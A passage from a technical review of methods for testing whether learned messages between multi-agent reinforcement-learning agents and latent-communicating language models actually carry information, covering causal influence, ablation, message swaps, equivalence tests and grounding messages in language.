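The constant also makes the 2% criterion looser than it sounds. With two actions, 2% of the minimum is about 0.028 nats. If the receiver took an action 39% of the time after one message and 61% of the time after another, equally likely message, the difference would fall within that margin, though most people would call it an effect. The averages and the scrambling test are better evidence that the messages hardly mattered.

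A quicker test is to check the weights in the receiver's first layer. If the weights on the message are all zero, the receiver can't be listening. But large weights don't prove that the message affects the receiver's actions. In Lowe's agents, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs.

Counting how many messages the receiver tells apart is a more demanding test than checking whether a message has any effect. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) defines a receiver's sensitivity to a message as the number of other messages that would have led it to behave differently. Suppose A has eight symbols, and B stops after one of them but flies on after any other. B's sensitivity is 7 for the stop symbol and 1 for each of the rest. An auditor who tested only the stop symbol might think that B distinguished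 all eight.

### Influence as a training reward

Jaques and colleagues used causal influence to train agents as well as to study them. In their setup, the output that chooses agent k's messages earns αe + βc, where e is the reward from the task, c is a bonus for influence, and α and β set the balance. The bonus is

c = Σ KL( p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ),

where the sum runs over the other agents j, s_j is what agent j observes, and m_k is the message k sent one step earlier. The first distribution describes what j is likely to do given that message. The second is the average of what j would do across the messages k could have sent. In the example where B stops with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each message earns a bonus of 0.53 bits. Averaged over the messages, the bonus equals the mutual information that CIC measures.

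They tested this in two games in which agents collect apples for themselves but all do better if they cooperate. Agents with the bonus learned faster and collected more in total for most of training. In one game, Cleanup, agents did best with α set to zero, which meant the message output learned from influence alone. Agents without the bonus showed almost no sign of coordinating through messages.

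Jaques and colleagues argue that the bonus would not teach agents to manipulate each other, because receivers, whose actions are trained only on the task reward, will learn to respond to messages only if they help. They also found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game, Harvest. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison covers 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, and a combination that trains well may produce agents that are both more influenced by messages and better at collecting apples.

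The reply also depends on the receiver having learned enough to ignore bad messages. Zuo and colleagues describe a receiver that could choose the best action from its own history but follows a misleading message and earns less, so the message has a large influence and a negative value. A message can also have influence without helping or harming the receiver. If two detours are equally long, B could let a meaningless bit from A decide between them. The influence would be as high as one bit, although the message wouldn't increase B's reward. Jaques and colleagues note that a sender that lies will lose influence over repeated encounters, but that this may not protect a receiver that meets the sender only once.

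*Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) raises another objection to the bonus, arguing that rewarding immediate changes in behavior turns messages into commands. People take in a lot of information that they don't act on until later, if at all. In the paper's alternative design, the receiver uses a message to predict what it will see later, stores the prediction in memory and then chooses its actions. The aim is for the receiver to act on a reliable report as if it had seen the thing itself. For an auditor, "turn left" and "the right door is blocked" are very different messages, but they may have the same CIC.

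Researchers have continued to use influence as a reward. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent when its actions affect another agent's next state. But once a team has been trained for influence, a high influence score is no longer independent evidence that its messages are useful. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents may exploit any single measure, and recommend using several.

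### Removing messages from trained teams

Ablation, a simpler kind of intervention, replaces a trained team's messages with a constant or with noise and measures how much worse the team does. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) used ablation on two agents that had to occupy two different goal tiles on a six-by-six grid. At each step, each agent sent one bit to the other.

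Hill and colleagues first counted the agents' moves after each message. Agent 1 moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0, but only 4.53% of the time after a 1. They took this as a sign that the messages influenced behavior. But both agents could see all the positions, and the count combined all situations, so agent 2 may simply have tended to send 0 in layouts where agent 1 needed to go up.

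The ablation, which set every message to 0, was the better test. It lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 88.6% and raised the average number of steps from 4.39 to 4.43. In a second version, where agents could see only three tiles away, it lowered the success rate from 31.89% to 30.26%. Hill and colleagues concluded that the agents were using the messages, and that communication became more valuable when the agents could see less.

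The numbers hardly support this. The paper gives no error bars or number of test episodes for these comparisons. If the episodes were independent, a difference of 0.8 percentage points would need about 12,000 episodes per condition to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference of 1.6 points would need about 6,000. Even then, the benefit would be very small and would apply only to the particular agents tested, and retraining might change it.

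Setting every message to 0 causes another problem, because 0 is one of the two normal messages. If the agents mostly sent 0 anyway, the intervention changed few messages. When an agent would have sent 1, its partner received a false message, which could do more harm than no message. The small drop could therefore understate or overstate the value of the channel. Separate tests with every message set to 1 and with messages drawn at random in their usual proportions would have helped to settle this.

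Other results from the same study also suggest that the agents communicated poorly. When each agent could see only its partner's goal, and so needed to exchange information to succeed, training failed. On a ten-by-ten grid, agents with the one-bit channel succeeded 30.8% of the time and agents trained without a channel 0.0%. This gap is weaker evidence for communication than it seems, because two agents wandering at random for 200 steps would occasionally land on different goals. The score of 0.0% therefore suggests that training without the channel went wrong, and not only that the agents lacked information.

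*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, studies receivers that could get the information they needed only from messages. In one task, one agent saw whether the correct choice was left or right, and both agents had to choose. In the other, one agent saw where a reward was buried on a four-by-four grid, and its partner had to dig it up. In 100 trials of each task, performance fell significantly both when the researchers replaced messages with random ones and when they set them to zero. In the first task, an agent earns 1 for a correct choice and loses 0.1 for a wrong one, so an uninformed agent earns an average of 0.45 by guessing, less than half of what it could earn with a correct message. Hill's agents needed messages much less, at least in the version where they could see everything.

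A single episode can also suggest that an agent is responding to messages. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent reverses direction as soon as a teammate reports finding the prey. The message is a likely explanation because the agent cannot see the prey itself. Replaying the same step with a different message would show whether the agent would have turned anyway.

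### When two methods disagree about a message

Hill's study and the study of buried rewards changed the messages. In *What are you saying?* (2025), Meli, Morasso and colleagues instead tried to infer the messages' effect by analyzing the network and its logs. Three simulated robots had to reach three targets without colliding, and each broadcast two numbers. Robots that learned their own messages had smaller drops in reward late in training than robots that had no channel or used messages designed by the researchers.

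Meli and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which gradually changes a network's input from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part. By this measure, a robot's actions depended mostly on its own velocity and the position of a target, and the messages had no significant effect. The researchers then recorded the trained team and applied causal discovery, which finds variables that remain related over time after accounting for the others. This linked the messages of two robots to each other's positions and velocities. The two robots were heading for neighboring targets, and the researchers concluded that the robots were communicating to avoid a collision.

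These results conflict because a message can affect another robot's position only by changing that robot's actions. Small effects on many actions might add up to a visible change of course, and the published gradients cover only one of the robots. Or the link between messages and positions may not be causal. The method assumes that the recorded data include every common cause, and two robots approaching neighboring targets will have related movements and messages even if neither uses the other's messages. Meli and colleagues did not remove or change any messages in the trained team, so their study does not show how much the robots relied on them. Replaying the approach with one robot's messages altered would test this directly.

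### Choosing what to put in place of a message

Setting a message to zero is not the same as removing it unless the receiver learned in training to treat zero as silence. Suppose B's network learned from messages near +4 for a blocked corridor and −4 for a clear one. Zero is halfway between them, and B may never have received anything like it. If B then crashes into a wall, the crash may show only that its network handles unfamiliar input badly. Lowe and colleagues therefore warn against treating a drop in reward after zeroing as proof of useful communication.

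Researchers who study how other neural networks work internally have the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a language model's components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which misleads the model with the replacement value. Hill's zeros were partly spoofing, because an agent that would have received a 1 received a 0 instead.

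The average message is a common alternative, but it can be just as unfamiliar to the receiver. For example, if a sender uses only +4 and −4 equally often, the average is zero, which the receiver has never seen. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), replacing parts of an image network with their average values did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. Adding random noise is a third option, but it may also produce values that the receiver has never seen.

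*The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling probably the most principled choice. Resampling replaces a value with one that the network produced for a different input, so every replacement occurs naturally. For a robot team, this means delivering a real message from another situation, called a mismatched message. The researcher averages the effects of many such replacements, rather than measuring the effect of one average message. With +4 and −4, B always receives a familiar message, and the test shows what happens when that message is wrong. But the combination of message and situation may still be unfamiliar, for example when the message contradicts B's own sonar.

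*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that find their way through mazes. Before every move, the agents exchange messages four times. Each message contains a learned vector and a tentative choice of action, which the sender revises after each exchange. Removing the vector from the messages lowered the success rate only slightly, but removing the tentative choice lowered it sharply, especially in large teams.

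The sharp drop might have been a reaction to missing input, so the researchers ran another version in which each agent kept revising its choice privately but sent its neighbors only its initial choice, in the usual format. Success fell to about the same level. This suggests that the receivers needed the revisions, not just input in the usual format. Delivering messages to the wrong agents also lowered success.

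### Relying on messages and needing them

Even a well-chosen replacement tests only the team being studied. Vyaltsev and colleagues note that their own results show what the trained agents rely on, not how well agents would do if they had trained without part of the message. *BASED-XAI* (2022) discusses a related criticism of ablation in general, that without retraining, a drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input instead of the lost information.

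A team can rely on far more messages than its task requires. Zuo and colleagues deleted random messages from teams playing a StarCraft combat scenario. The win rate of a team trained with full communication collapsed once the researchers deleted more than 20% to 30% of its messages. Another team of the same type had learned to stop sending low-value messages and sent fewer than 5% of the possible messages. It still won about 90% of its games when the researchers deleted nearly 80% of its messages.

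Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring how much communication improves performance by training one team with a channel and another without it. This avoids giving agents unfamiliar inputs, and a higher reward with the channel is good evidence that communication helps. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because agents may learn fixed habits that achieve the same coordination without messages. A crash investigator should still test the team that crashed, because even if a team retrained without messages flew safely, that would not show whether a message caused this crash.

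### Delayed effects and combinations

One-step measures such as CIC capture only a message's effect on the receiver's next action. Suppose A warns B about a blocked corridor when B is still ten steps from the junction. B's next action is to fly straight ahead whatever A sends, so the one-step influence is zero, but B may store the warning and take the detour later. An investigator who ignores B's memory could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a turn to the latest message when an earlier one caused it. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold the receiver's memory and observation fixed when they compare messages.

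To catch delayed effects, an investigator can copy the simulation when an agent sends a message, deliver different messages in the copies and let each run for many steps. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's usual range and following the agents near the sender for a limited time. Chance events will also make the copies diverge, so the investigator has to run each message several times or use the same sequence of random numbers in all the copies.

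The timing of the test matters too. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and that messages and responses were closely related only in those steps. An average over a flight could make a channel look nearly useless even if it prevents a collision once an hour. It would be better to report the largest effects, and when they occurred, alongside the average.

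Combinations of messages are harder to test. If ten drones each send one message, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose which to remove. Over 20 steps, the drones send 200 messages, and there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations. Testing messages one at a time requires only 200 comparisons, but it misses duplicate warnings and messages that matter only if another one arrives.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles such cases by averaging how much a message adds to every possible set of the others. Computing it exactly requires testing every combination, and Zuo and colleagues note that estimates from a sample vary widely. Their faster method removes one message at a time, but they acknowledge that it may not fully capture interactions between messages. An investigator with a specific suspicion can test far fewer combinations. For example, if two drones might have reported the same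 obstacle, four runs are enough: with both reports, only the first, only the second, and neither.

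## Message-swap tests on language models that exchange internal states

Some of the most detailed message-swap experiments so far involve language models instead of robots. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state and two more vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information about that token when it processes later ones. The stored keys and values make up the model's KV cache.

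Language-model agents that work together usually send each other text. In LatentMAS, the sender passes its KV cache instead. The software puts this cache in front of the receiver's own, layer by layer, so the receiver continues as though it had processed the sender's material itself. Other systems pass hidden states or only part of the cache. The aim is to keep information that a model discards when it chooses particular words.

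Nobody can read a cache as text, so the same question arises for these agents as for robots with learned messages. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that a higher score doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender knew, because the extra computation alone might help.

### Separating presence from content

Suppose a sender has produced one message for each of 500 questions. A researcher can deliver mismatched messages by reassigning them so that every question gets a message produced for a different question. The set of 500 messages stays the same, and only their pairing with the questions changes.

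Let U_match be the average score with the right messages, U_mis the score with mismatched ones and U_none the score with no message. Then

U_match − U_none = (U_mis − U_none) + (U_match − U_mis).

The first bracket is the presence effect, the change from receiving any genuine message. The second is the content effect, the change from receiving the right one. The split is exact because it only adds and subtracts U_mis.

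The content effect compares right content with wrong content rather than with no content, so it depends on how the researcher picks the replacements. Suppose drone B guesses correctly half the time without a message and always follows drone A's bit when it gets one. If every replacement bit comes from a flight where the corridor was in the opposite state, B is always wrong, and the total gain of 50 points splits into a presence effect of −50 and a content effect of +100. If the replacements come from random flights, half of them are right by chance, and the split is 0 and +50, even though the drones behave the same way in both tests.

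### Opposite effects behind one score

Zhang and Emu applied this split to LatentMAS, using Qwen3 models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). For each question, they also tested four mismatched messages of similar length and averaged the results. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

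| Benchmark | Model | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K | 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

More than half of the 15-point gain on MATH-500 remained when the message was about a different problem. On GSM8K, the smaller model showed a harmful presence effect and a helpful content effect, both with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. Because these effects partly offset each other, the total of −1.00 looks like no effect.

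The samples were small. The 4B result on MATH-500 comes from one run on 60 questions, and the interval for its content effect is 0.42 to 12.50 points. With four mismatched messages per question, the lower bound equals one answer out of 240, so this result is weak evidence for a content effect.

Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate a message for itself, using the same amount of computation. With the 8B model on MATH-500, the receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, and also 10 points higher than with no message. Its own message therefore didn't help, even though it was about the right problem, while a sender's message about the wrong problem raised the score by 8 points. The test used only 40 questions, so this may not hold up, but it suggests that a separate sender can help for reasons unrelated to the information it has about the question.

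The researchers also measured influence on the receiver's first output token, using a method similar to CIC. Large effects on that token did not reliably accompany higher scores.

### Receivers that need the sender's facts

On these benchmarks the receiver can see the whole question, so a small content effect may mean either that the channel fails or that the receiver does not need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) separates these explanations by adding a task the receiver cannot solve alone. The sender sees four invented facts, each linking a random seven-letter name to a random seven-letter signal word. The receiver sees one signal word and has to pick the matching name from four options.

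With LatentMAS and the 8B model, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had instead processed four facts in the same format that were irrelevant to the question, accuracy was 23% to 25%, about what guessing would give. With mismatched messages, which came from a different question, accuracy was 11% to 12%. The receiver was acting on the mismatched messages, since about 64% of its answers matched the correct option for the question the message came from, compared with 21% to 23% in the irrelevant-facts condition.

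The gap between relevant and irrelevant facts was also large in the four other models tested. But a channel may not deliver the information a receiver needs. In a system called C2C, a trained network converts one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version and got 23% accuracy with the right message and 21% to 25% with mismatched ones. A third system, KVComm, passes on the cache from only some layers. It scored 31% to 33% with the right messages and 22% to 23% with mismatched ones. Receivers that got the facts as text were almost always right.

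C2C's converter may also change the receiver's behavior regardless of what the sender's message contains. To isolate this effect, *Draft-KV* (2026) averages the converter's outputs over mismatched messages for the same question and measures the receiver's accuracy with that average.

### Showing that an effect is small

When Cheng and colleagues swapped messages on standard benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed. On GSM8K, the 8B model scored 93.68% with both the right messages and mismatched ones. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that an effect is negligible, because a small or noisy experiment can also miss a real one. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen margin.

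They set the margin at 2.8 percentage points because the developers of LatentMAS had reported an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text. They then test two hypotheses, that the content effect is +2.8 or more and that it is −2.8 or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2.8 and +2.8.

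For example, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, five runs gave content effects of +1.2, −2.0, +2.4, −1.0 and +1.4 points. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 1.83, so the standard error is 1.83/√5, or 0.82. With five runs, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors each way, from −1.34 to +2.14. This interval lies within the margin, so the test establishes equivalence.

All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed the equivalence test. Mistral-Nemo-12B did not pass on either of its two benchmarks after a correction for multiple tests, so equivalence remains unproven for that model.

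An effect counted as "equivalent" here could still be nonzero. Only two of the seven intervals would have fit within a margin of 1 point, and none within half a point. LatentMAS's reported gains for the tested combinations ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points, so content could still explain some of them. The five runs also used the same questions and swaps, so the intervals cover randomness in the receiver's answers but not the choice of questions. Zhang and Emu used a stricter margin of 1 point, but with much smaller samples they could not establish equivalence for any of the effects they compared with it.

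The two studies agree better than their headline results suggest. Cheng and colleagues also tested the 4B model on GSM8K without any message, and it scored 92.36%, compared with 89.24% with mismatched messages and 90.76% with the right ones. The total effect of −1.60 percentage points is therefore the sum of a presence effect of −3.12 and a content effect of +1.52. Both effects have the same signs as Zhang and Emu's but are smaller. I would put more weight on the smaller figures, which come from 500 questions with five runs each.

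### A useful message about the wrong patient

The MedQA results show most clearly why the choice of replacement matters. The 8B model scored 75.2% with the right cache. Its score fell by only 0.4 points with a cache from a different question, but by 14.7 points, to 60.5%, with a cache of zeros. A researcher who had run only the test with zeros might have concluded that the sender's medical reasoning was valuable.

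Without any cache, the receiver scored 64.2%. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 therefore came from the zeros lowering the score, 10.6 from receiving any genuine cache and 0.4 from receiving the right one.

Much of the middle part may come from better formatting. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when the receiver had the right cache. Among the readable answers, accuracy was higher without a cache (82%) than with the right one (76%). The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so this does not show that the cache made the receiver's reasoning worse, but better formatting alone could account for the whole benefit.

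### Replacing a single fact

A mismatched message may lower accuracy by disrupting the receiver in some general way. To rule this out in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) changed one of the sender's facts and checked whether the receiver switched to the answer the new fact implied. Their agents were diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise it over several passes. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each.

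In one task, the answer depended on a chain of two to four facts divided between the agents. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of problems that looked identical to the receiver but differed in one of the sender's facts, and so had different answers. Accuracy was 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a mismatched one. When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%.

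The two figures of 72.9% are not independent, because replacing the fact turns one problem into the other member of its pair. The receiver should therefore follow the new fact about as often as it solves ordinary problems. The substitution still shows that the message steers the receiver to a specific answer. However, the researchers had trained this channel with supervision, partly to make the receiver distinguish right messages from mismatched ones. The result shows that a channel trained this way can carry facts, but not that agents trained only on reward will develop one.

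The researchers also used science questions from the QASC benchmark, giving each agent one of the two facts needed. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with mismatched ones. The 8.2-point gain from the right messages splits into −25.8 for presence (mismatched messages versus none) and +34.0 for content (right messages versus mismatched ones). Most of the 34 points reflect the harm done by mismatched messages rather than an improvement in the team's performance. The mismatched messages probably pushed the receiver towards a wrong option, because each came from a question with a different answer and training had encouraged messages to preserve the answer.

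### Applying the test to control policies

Swapping messages should be easier with small control policies than with language models. In a simulator, an investigator can create pairs of flights that differ only in whether the corridor is blocked, swap A's messages between them and repeat this thousands of times. Investigators can also use equivalence tests with these policies, measuring reward or collisions instead of correct answers.

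The presence effect is harder to define than the content effect, which only compares genuine messages with each other, because it requires a "no message" condition. A language model can answer questions without another agent's cache, because it learned to do so before anyone connected it to one, but a drone that received a message at every step of training has no natural "no message" condition.

Another difference is that drones exchange messages throughout a flight, so one swapped message may change where B goes, what A sees next and what A then sends. An investigator can test the effect of a single message by swapping it, or test the channel by replacing A's whole sequence with one from another flight. The replacement sequence may soon refer to places that B never reached.

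Random swaps, unlike paired flights, can also miss a channel that matters only in rare situations. Suppose the corridor is blocked on 1% of flights and B follows A's bit perfectly. A bit from another randomly chosen flight will differ from the correct one only about 2% of the time. Success falls from 100% to 98%, which is within a margin of 2.8 points, even though B depends entirely on A to avoid the obstacle.

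Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) have already applied the swap to a small policy in *Latent Telepathy*. In their simulation, a stationary scout can see which of two corridors contains a hazard, and a second robot must choose a corridor without seeing the hazard. The scout sends 64 numbers from an image encoder that the researchers trained without reward and then froze. The part of the second robot's policy that chooses the route has 4,483 parameters and learned from reward alone.

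Three trained policies chose the safe corridor every time with the right message. The rate fell to 50.7% with the image content set to zero, 49.2% with a real message from another simulated environment and 45.8% with noise. The policies therefore needed the right content, but the route chooser had no other source of information about the hazard. The test is more informative when the receiver also has useful sensors. It had them in a simpler grid version, where corrupting the messages made 10 of 12 successful policies fail. The other two had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if necessary.

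The scout did not learn what to send, so this is not a test of an invented code. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* comes closer, because it studies agents that learn their own symbols and replaces some of those symbols with ones from other episodes. But the replaced symbols are echoes of an agent's own messages, not messages from its partner. Vyaltsev and colleagues swapped messages only among agents in the same maze, not between episodes. No published study appears to have combined swaps between episodes with an equivalence test on a team whose senders and receivers both learned from reward.

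## Training messages to carry known meanings, and testing them on people

Swapping messages can show that drone B depends on what drone A sends, but the operator still has to work out what the messages mean. Grounding messages during training avoids much of that work. If every team trains with the same penalty for sending 0 when the corridor is blocked, 1 will mean "blocked" for every team, and the operator will know the code before the first flight.

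Most grounding methods add a second term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = L_RL + λ L_ground.

L_RL falls as the agents earn more reward. L_ground falls as the messages come closer to a target the designer chooses, and λ sets the weight of L_ground. The target may be the sender's observation, a teammate's message or an English sentence.

### Reconstructing what the sender saw

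Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, used the sender's own observation as the target. One network turns the agent's view into a list of 128 numbers, φ(o). An encoder compresses the list into a message, a short string of bits, and a decoder estimates the list from the message. The added loss is ‖φ(o) − φ̂‖², where φ̂ is the decoder's estimate, and it is zero when the estimate matches the list exactly. Reward trains the agent's actions but not the encoder.

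The researchers tried this in three tasks. In CIFAR Game, two agents each see a photograph and have to name the category of the other agent's photograph. In RedBlueDoors, two agents earn a point if they open the red door before the blue one. In FindGoal, three agents search a grid, and the score is the number of steps until all of them reach the goal.

| Training | CIFAR Game, reward | RedBlueDoors, reward | FindGoal, steps |
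|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Messages trained on reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Reward plus signaling and listening biases | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

The third row uses the method of Eccles and colleagues. Reconstruction did best in every task, although a reward of 0.35 in the photograph game is still low. When the researchers also let reward shape the messages, performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in FindGoal.

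These messages describe what the sender sees, but the meanings of their symbols aren't given, and Lin and colleagues note that two agents may use different symbols for the same things. Designers normally discard each agent's decoder after training, but an analyst who keeps it can at least turn that agent's messages back into approximate image features. The method also doesn't distinguish important parts of the view from unimportant ones. If the posters on the corridor walls vary more than the obstacles do, A may use most of its bits to describe the posters.

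### Matching messages across agents

Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, used the other agents' messages as the target. They reasoned that agents in the same episode see different parts of one situation, so their messages should be more similar to each other than to messages from other episodes. For a message m, let H be the other messages that agents sent in the same episode within five time steps, and let K be all the other messages in the batch, from every episode. The loss for m is

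−(1/|H|) Σ log [exp(m·h/η) / Σ exp(m·k/η)],

where the outer sum runs over every h in H and the inner sum over every k in K. All messages have length 1, and η is 0.1.

Suppose K contains only one message from a teammate and one from another episode. If m has a dot product of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second, the fraction is e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹) and the loss is about 0.0003. If m is equally similar to both, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore makes messages from the same episode more similar to each other and less similar to other messages.

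This method beat reconstruction in three tasks, and both beat DIAL, which passes gradients through the channel. It also brought the agents closer to a common code, so one dictionary could serve a whole team fairly well. Lo and colleagues gave every agent the same observation and measured the cosine similarity of their messages, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across the three tasks, the average similarity was 0.92 to 0.98 for this method, 0.80 to 0.89 for reconstruction, and 0.50 to 0.69 for DIAL.

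In a harder version of FindGoal, probes identified which of five regions contained the goal with 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for reconstruction. This is consistent with how the loss works, because the goal's position is the same for every agent throughout an episode and usually differs between episodes. The loss should discourage agents from encoding facts that concern only one of them, such as A's battery level, since these make A's messages less like its teammates'. An operator may therefore be unable to learn the battery level from such messages.

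Rotating all the messages together doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't change the loss, and a retrained team may still need a new dictionary. Lo and colleagues report that existing methods do poorly with partners from outside the team.

### A limited set of tokens

An operator can learn a dozen signals more easily than a space of vectors. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) restricted agents' messages to a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes. At each step, the sender's network converts its hidden state into one of these prototypes. Unlike arbitrary symbols, prototypes can be near or far from each other, and these distances may reflect similarities in meaning.

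In one task, a parent has to find a lost child on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent playing the child used only nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid, and nearby prototypes tended to stand for nearby patches. The distance between two prototypes explained about half of the variation in the distance between the places they referred to. With one-hot symbols, which are all equally far apart, distance explained none of it.

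The researchers also wanted agents to send fewer messages. They first trained the agents with the channel always open, then rewarded them for sending, and finally penalized them for departing from a set budget. The table shows the results in a traffic task where cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction.

| Messages | Success, easy junction | Success, medium junction | Training epochs, medium junction |
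|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, every step | 99.3% | 99.7% | 675 |
| Prototypes, every step | 99.3% | 95.9% | 927 |
| Prototypes, learned gate | 97.7% | 92.0% | 1,518 |
| Prototypes, with budget | 98.3% | 94.7% | 1,123 |

On the medium junction, switching from continuous messages to prototypes raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points, from 0.3% to 4.1%. That is nearly fourteen times as high, which would matter a great deal for real vehicles.

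Cars announced themselves on entering the junction and afterwards sent informative tokens only at certain points. In between, they often sent a "null" token that did not correspond to any particular place, so Karten and colleagues estimate that agents could drop at least 30% of their messages. Other cars might still infer from a null token that someone is there, so performance is a better test of whether the token matters than its apparent meaning. On the medium junction, agents with a budget of 50% sent messages 44.5% of the time and succeeded in 94.7% of runs. With a budget of 30%, they sent messages 26.1% of the time and succeeded in 93.1% of runs. After retraining, agents could therefore do without most messages with little loss in performance.

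### English sentences as targets

Prototypes still leave someone to find out what each token means. LangGround, a method from Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, ties messages to English:

1. Agents driven by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, play the task through a text interface. The researchers record what each agent observes, does and writes to its teammates.
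2. A text-embedding model turns each written message into a list of 256 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. While the reinforcement-learning agents train, the algorithm looks up each agent's current observation and action in these records. If it finds a sentence with embedding r, it adds 1 − cos(m, r) to the loss, where m is the agent's message and cos is the cosine similarity. If it finds none, the message gets no language target at that step.
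4. To read a message after training, an operator finds the recorded sentence whose embedding is most similar to it.

In one task, three agents had to find a stationary prey on a five-by-five grid, and they could see either one square around them or only their own square. In another, three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five rooms, and each agent carried only two of the three kinds of wire cutter. The records contained 1,893 to 2,550 examples per task. An agent at position (0, 3) that could not see the prey sent messages whose nearest recorded sentence was "moving down from (0, 3)".

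Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combined this language loss with reconstruction, contrastive learning and discrete tokens in a method called GLC. They also reran the earlier methods. The table gives the average number of steps to finish each task.

| Method | Prey, one square of vision | Prey, no vision | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
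| No channel | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| IC3Net, trained on reward | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| Reconstruction | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| LangGround | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| GLC | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |

LangGround did at least as well as the ungrounded IC3Net, so grounding in English did not slow the team down. LangGround did no better than reconstruction, which gives the operator no English. GLC was fastest and used 32 bits per message instead of 8,192. However, another table in the same paper lists GLC's average in the bomb task as 18.2 steps, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

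Removing the language loss from GLC gave the most informative result for interpretation. The agents took modestly more steps in the prey task without vision (10.9 instead of 9.1), but the similarity between their messages and GPT-4's sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.06. The messages were still useful to the agents, even though they were no longer trained to resemble English.

### Agents that exchange words

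In LangGround, the agents exchange vectors, and a sentence is only an interpretation of a vector. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents to send words. The researchers first wrote a simple language for each task. In a hunting game, the language described the positions of visible prey with words such as "North" and "East". A set of rules, which they call the oracle, produced the right description of any observation.

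The sender learns to describe its observation as an image-captioning system would. For a description with words t_1 to t_K, the added loss is

−Σ log p(t_k | o, t_1, …, t_(k−1)),

where p is the probability the network gives to each correct word, given the observation o and the words before it. A separate contrastive loss trains the receiver's language network. It makes the representation of a description similar to that of the matching observations and different from those of others. Reward continues to train the agents' actions.

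These agents ended with higher scores than agents with ungrounded vectors in all five tasks, over seven training runs per task, while sending an average of only 1.19 words at a time. They also beat a version of LangGround. That version sent four numbers per message instead of 256, so the comparison may understate what LangGround can do.

Part of the improvement did not come from communication. Agents that learned the language but had no channel did better than agents with neither, presumably because learning to describe prey helps an agent notice where the prey are. Li and colleagues make a similar point about LangGround, whose language loss also encourages agents to copy GPT-4's actions. A higher score after grounding is therefore not evidence that the receivers understand the messages.

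### Actions that depend on named concepts

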